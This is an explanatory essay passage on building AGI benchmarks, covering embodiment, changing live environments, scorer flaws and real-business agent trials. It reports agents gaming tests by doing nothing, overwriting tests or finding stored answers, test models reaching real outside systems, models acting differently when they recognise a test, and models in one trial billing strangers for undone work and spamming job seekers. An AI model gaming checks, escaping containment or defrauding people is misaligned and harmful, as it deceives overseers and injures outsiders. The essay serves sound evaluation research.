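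There is little evidence about the latest models. The video scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the robot trial used Gemini 3.1 Pro, also an older model, as its planner, so both probably understate what is possible in December 2026. Hearing is the least well covered. None of the three studies scores it separately, and when a robot fails after a spoken request, the result doesn't show whether it misheard.

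### Do bad sensors and motors count against intelligence?

Suppose a robot drops a glass. Its gripper may be too weak, its movements may be clumsy, or its plan for holding the glass may be poor. A poor plan clearly shows a lack of intelligence, while a weak gripper doesn't, any more than a broken wrist would. Clumsiness is harder to classify because, in people, the brain controls the hand, and a stroke can make someone clumsy without damaging the hand. So the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give, that they want to measure the mind, justifies ignoring the gripper but not the skill of controlling it.

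A better reason for leaving out motor skill is that people paralysed from birth can be generally intelligent. But the same is true of people who are blind or deaf, so it is hard to see why a test should require sight and hearing but not movement. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a typical educated adult does not justify leaving out movement, because such an adult can also do physical tasks such as tying shoelaces.

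Testers can find out whether a system fails because of its body by letting a person control that body. Sun and colleagues did this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a crowd of 30 pedestrians. A person at a keyboard scored 92.7 out of 100 for speed, success, safety and keeping a polite distance. The better of two conventional navigation programs scored 43.1. The robot was evidently capable of crossing, so the program caused the low score. If the person had also failed, the tester would have had good reason to suspect the body or the controls.

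Shi and colleagues didn't include such a comparison, but they point out that OmniAct's planner can't improve the programs that move the robot. When those programs can't do a task, a better planner can only look for a workaround.

### Defining AGI and predicting usefulness

Morris and colleagues are right that a definition of AGI can leave out physical skill without losing much. It would lose much more by leaving out situations in which nobody has described what matters, such as the room with the cup. A virtual room with simple controls can test how a system handles such situations, and a version for blind people could use sound or touch. The tester should say which senses and actions the test covered, because most people would assume that an "AGI" can also see.

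Someone who wants to predict how useful a system will be can't make the same allowances. If a warehouse robot drops a box, the manager has the same problem whether the gripper or the planner failed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. To predict usefulness, a tester should list what a worker has to see, hear and handle in the job, then test the whole system, including its body.

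OpenAI's charter falls between the two, because it defines AGI by "economically valuable work", much of which is physical. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics research in 2021 that the company probably didn't mean to include physical work. If such work made up 55% of the total value, a system that outperformed people at everything else would meet the charter's standard of outperforming them at "most" of the work only if physical work were excluded.

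## Why are realistic, changing test environments hard to build?

An airline cancels a flight from Lisbon to Vienna. The passenger asks an AI system to get her there by ten the next morning for at most $400, and to change her hotel booking to match. This would be a good benchmark task because people need such things done, it takes many steps, and the situation may change halfway through. Running it on the live websites of airlines, railways and hotels would make it as realistic as a test can be, but the tester would have trouble at every stage.

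Feng and colleagues, who proposed the seven criteria for an AGI test, also list six difficulties in designing one. All six come up in the trip.

| Difficulty | What it means | In the trip example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-standard output | No familiar measure fits the result | The result is a set of bookings with several companies |
| Output space explosion | Many answers are acceptable, some more than others | A dawn flight, a night train or two buses might all do |
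| Subjective feedback | Users judge the same result differently | One passenger wants to save money, another wants to sleep |
| Long feedback loops | The outcome takes many steps or a long time | A faulty ticket may come to light only at the gate |
| Complicated environment | The setting is hard to create and check | The test needs timetables, payments and an inbox |
| Super-evaluation | The system outdoes its judges | No judge can tell whether a clever route is the best one |

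The 2024 list leaves out two problems that auditors have since found in widely used benchmarks: test environments break after release, and systems can get full marks without doing the task.

### Websites that change between runs

One system may try the task at noon and find a seat for $180. Another tries an hour later, when that seat is gone and the next one costs $420. The second system fails at what is now a different task.

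Over months, the websites themselves change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of things to do on the web. They found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, had the same problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The scoring program looked for particular elements on a page, so it could fail a system that had done the job. As a result, the best open-source agent's score in that section was 28 percentage points too low. (This was the original OSWorld, not the newer version 2.0 that Astra took.)

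The two teams recommend opposite remedies. Zhu and colleagues turned their audit into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which they advise testers to freeze the environment at release and avoid relying on outside websites that keep changing. Xue and colleagues instead test agents on live websites with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites, and plan to replace tasks that break with new ones of similar difficulty. They argue that a recorded copy of a website is incomplete, so an agent can only follow the route somebody recorded, and that full replicas of modern sites are very hard to build.

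A frozen environment is better for comparing systems released six months apart, and *AGIBenchmark* uses one for its disrupted rail trip. Live sites are better for testing whether a system can use today's airline websites. But even Online-Mind2Web isn't a fair sample of the web, because Xue and colleagues had to leave out sites with strong protection against bots.

### Restoring the starting state

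After the first run books a ticket to Vienna, somebody has to cancel it, recover the money, restore the old hotel booking and delete the confirmation emails before the next system starts. Otherwise, the next system could read the solution in the inbox. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, similarly left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where the program under test could find them.

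Simulated environments are much easier to reset between runs. Ye and colleagues started every run of Claw-Eval in a fresh copy of its environment, using about 11,000 copies to test 14 models with three attempts at each task. On live travel sites, they could have had to undo bookings after each run.

### Someone has to play the passenger

A sensible system might ask the passenger whether she would accept a night train. Real passengers answer late, misread the question or change their minds when they see the price. Since hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, testers often use another AI model to play the user.

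In Claw-Eval's 38 conversation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 both played the client and judged the results. Ye and colleagues checked whether this favoured Claude by giving both roles to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude still came first among the three models they retested, leading by 2.6 points when either Claude or GPT-5.4 filled the two roles and by 5.3 when Gemini did.

So there is no sign of favouritism, though the lead doubled in one case. But the check only compares AI clients with one another. If all of them are clearer and more patient than people, every system will look better than it is, and the check won't reveal the problem. A tester could test for this by having people play the client in some of the tasks and comparing the scores.

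### Deciding whether the system succeeded

The passenger could reach Vienna on several flights or trains, so a scoring program that looks for one particular ticket will reject good solutions. A program that is too lenient will accept bad solutions, as happened with WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. Its scorer accepted answers that included the right phrase among irrelevant text, and for some tasks its AI judge accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

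People are better at recognising an unexpected but acceptable solution. Xue and colleagues had at least two people judge every run by six agents on 300 tasks, which required at least 3,600 judgements. They also built an automatic judge that picks out the important screenshots. Its verdicts matched people's about 85% of the time, and because its mistakes partly cancelled out, its estimates of the agents' overall success rates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare agents whose success rates are far apart, but the judge would still be wrong about one time in seven on whether an individual task, such as booking a trip, had succeeded.

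An AI judge can also overlook misconduct during a task. In the trip example, the agent might book the right trip but give the airline a false date of birth. Claw-Eval combines an AI judge with fixed checks on records of what the agent did, including the software services' own logs. An AI judge alone missed 44% of the safety violations that this combination detected.

An agent can pass some tests by doing nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks and so scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The scorer could instead require the agent to tell the customer which rule forbids the change.

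The audit found other ways to pass without the relevant skill. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests where the agent could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without finishing any job. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. A high score therefore couldn't rule out the use of these shortcuts, though the findings don't show that the agents on the leaderboards used them.

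Shortcuts can also make a test too easy for everyone. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular test of web agents. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google and looked for the answer on a page from the results. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web.

Testers can catch many of these faults before release. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task, to prove the task is possible, and investigating odd results in trial runs. For example, if agents succeed only on the hardest tasks, there is probably a shortcut. When they applied their checklist to a cybersecurity benchmark, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

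A test is harder to fix when the system is better at the task than its judges. A judge can confirm that a $310 route through Milan gets the passenger there on time, but may not know whether a better one existed. Even when experts can judge the work, doing so takes a lot of their time, as marking First Proof did. For mathematics, Feng and colleagues suggest the proof checker Lean, which can confirm a proof that few people could follow, but there is no equivalent for travel plans or legal advice.

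### Events that arrive while the system works

A second cancellation, just after the system has booked a new flight, would test whether it notices and changes its plan. On live websites, a tester can only wait for one to happen. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) schedules such events in a simulation instead. The benchmark, a successor to GAIA, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and cabs. In one scenario, the agent enters a property viewing in the calendar and has to update it if a friend suggests another time. Every system gets the same events, and the tester can repeat them.

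Time also keeps passing while the model thinks. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is going to order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran the timed tasks both with and without counting the models' thinking time.

| Model | Thinking time counted | Thinking time not counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
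| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1% | 26.7% |

At high effort, GPT-5 had the best overall score on the benchmark, 42.1%, but was too slow to pass any of the timed tasks. At minimal effort, it passed 5.2% of them. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster. The scores also depend on how quickly a company's servers respond, which matters to a passenger but has little to do with intelligence. It therefore makes sense to report both versions.

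Many simulations don't have a running clock. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the software behind Gaia2, contrasts that software with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In Vending-Bench, time moves only when the agent acts, so an agent could think for an hour without keeping a customer waiting. News arrives in a batch each simulated morning.

Gaia2's scorer compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or booking a cab, with a list that a person wrote in advance. It ignores actions that only look things up. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the scorer's verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time. An AI judge used on its own matched them 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes.

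However, this accuracy depends on each task having only one correct set of changes. The request to reach Vienna by ten for under $400 would have to become something like "book the cheapest train that arrives before ten". This version is easy to score, but the system no longer has to decide what would suit the passenger.

### Repeats, cost and waiting

The same system may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of its ability. Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. On scenarios that required adapting to new events, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored 42.1% and GPT-5 scored 40.4%, each with a standard error of a little over two points. That 1.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. To show that a gap this small was real, they would have needed about 14 times as many runs, or more than 40 per scenario.

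Repeating a task also shows how reliable a model is. Ye and colleagues made some of Claw-Eval's services fail at random, as real ones do. The share of tasks that models passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. The second measure matters more to a passenger, because she has only one trip.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper on shared test conditions for agents, lists the cost of one pass through Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks for different setups, including $171 for GPT-5 in one harness and $1,610 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another. GPT-5 also did slightly better, with 42.3% against 39.3%. At those prices, forty passes would cost about $7,000 for the first setup and $64,000 for the second.

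Spending more money doesn't always make testing faster. Feng and colleagues give the example of a health robot that monitors a patient continuously. A tester may need months to see whether the patient benefits.

Testing robots also takes physical work. Shi and colleagues needed 120 runs to test OmniAct, and people judged the results. Between runs, someone has to reset the scene, for example by putting a bottle back on the shelf. If each run and reset took 15 minutes, one round of testing would take 30 hours, as would each retest after a software change.

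The reset is never perfect either. The bottle ends up a centimetre to the left, the battery is lower and the gripper is slightly more worn. If one system always went first, wear on the robot could be mistaken for a difference between the systems, so the tester should vary the order.

### Tests in real businesses

Running a business is a long task in a changing environment, and profit is easy to measure. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, therefore has an AI model run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying bills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and couldn't stock the machine. After about 18 simulated days, it wrote that it was closing the business, then sent an emergency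 email about "unauthorized fees" when the charges continued.

Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI explains that each model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, but this is not a measured human score. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that the final balance is little help in explaining why an agent did well or badly. Some newer business simulations therefore trace gains and losses to particular decisions.

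In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same idea with a real machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the business was going so well that it was "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think people could do much better. He knows the project well, but he also co-founded Andon Labs. A proper comparison would need a person to run a similar machine for similar customers, and the staff of an AI company are unusual customers.

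In late 2026 Andon Labs ran a more ambitious test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each devised and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account and a web shop. The models could not send unsolicited messages, and had to deliver within 24 hours and give easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

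| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

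This resembles the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, but here the scoring was correct. Spending very little was the best way to keep the money over 77 hours. The trial was too short, because a new business normally pays for advertising before it has many customers. Over a year, Astra's low spending might well have put it last.

The ranking is also uncertain because each model had only five businesses. One business, which sold funeral programmes, accounted for half of Fable's total loss. The trial also had no comparison group of people starting businesses under the same rules. Faisal notes that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people, but a typical business has had more than three days to earn customers' trust. Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone, though they are getting close.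 The trial doesn't establish either point, since most human founders would probably also have lost money by the fourth day.

### Realism and containment

Tests in the real world can harm people who never agreed to take part. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts, but by then strangers had already received the messages. (The experiment also cost about $2,800 in fees for using the models, nearly eight times what the models spent on their businesses.)

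Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages was a sensible protection against this kind of harm, but it also meant that the trial couldn't show whether Astra, Fable or Neon would have sent spam if allowed to. Similarly, if the tester for the trip to Vienna blocks every payment above $400, the passenger's money is safe, but nobody learns whether the system would have respected her limit.

A simulation avoids the conflict only if it is actually sealed off from outside systems. In 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. Testers therefore have to check for open connections themselves. This is more important when the simulation is convincing, because a model that treats everything around it as simulated may act less cautiously if a real connection is open.

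A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for instance by following rules it would break elsewhere. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Andon Labs regards this as a weakness of simulations, whereas real trials can't be repeated. A Gemini model lost $6,000 at a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The loss is weak evidence that GPT is the better manager, because GPT wasn't tested in the same months with the same customers.

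Andon Labs' answer is a "digital clone", which copies a real business at one moment and continues it as a simulation. A tester could do the same with the cancelled flight by copying the timetable, the prices and the passenger's inbox. Every system would then start from the same realistic situation. But after that, the simulation has to generate the airline's replies, and a long run gives the model more chances to detect something unrealistic. Running a few tasks both live and in the clone would show whether systems behave differently in the two settings.

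### Choosing a test setting

| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites and businesses | High, though testers may have to leave out protected sites | Low, because sites, prices and customers change | High if testers have to undo purchases or need many repeats | Can harm outsiders |
| Recorded websites | Low, because the agent can't leave the recorded routes | Very high | Low | High, since nothing real changes |
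| Simulations | Moderate, depending on the invented people and events | High | High to build, lower to repeat | High if properly sealed off |
| Physical robots | High for the rooms and objects in the test | Limited by imperfect resets and wear | High, because people reset and judge the runs | Can damage property or injure people |

Simulations are the best choice for most of an AGI benchmark's digital tasks, since rival companies will want proof that their systems faced the same conditions. A smaller number of live trials, with low spending limits and a person ready to step in, can show what the simulation leaves out. If a system rebooked 90% of simulated trips but only 60% of comparable live ones, the testers would know their simulation was too easy, and the failed live trials would help them find out why.
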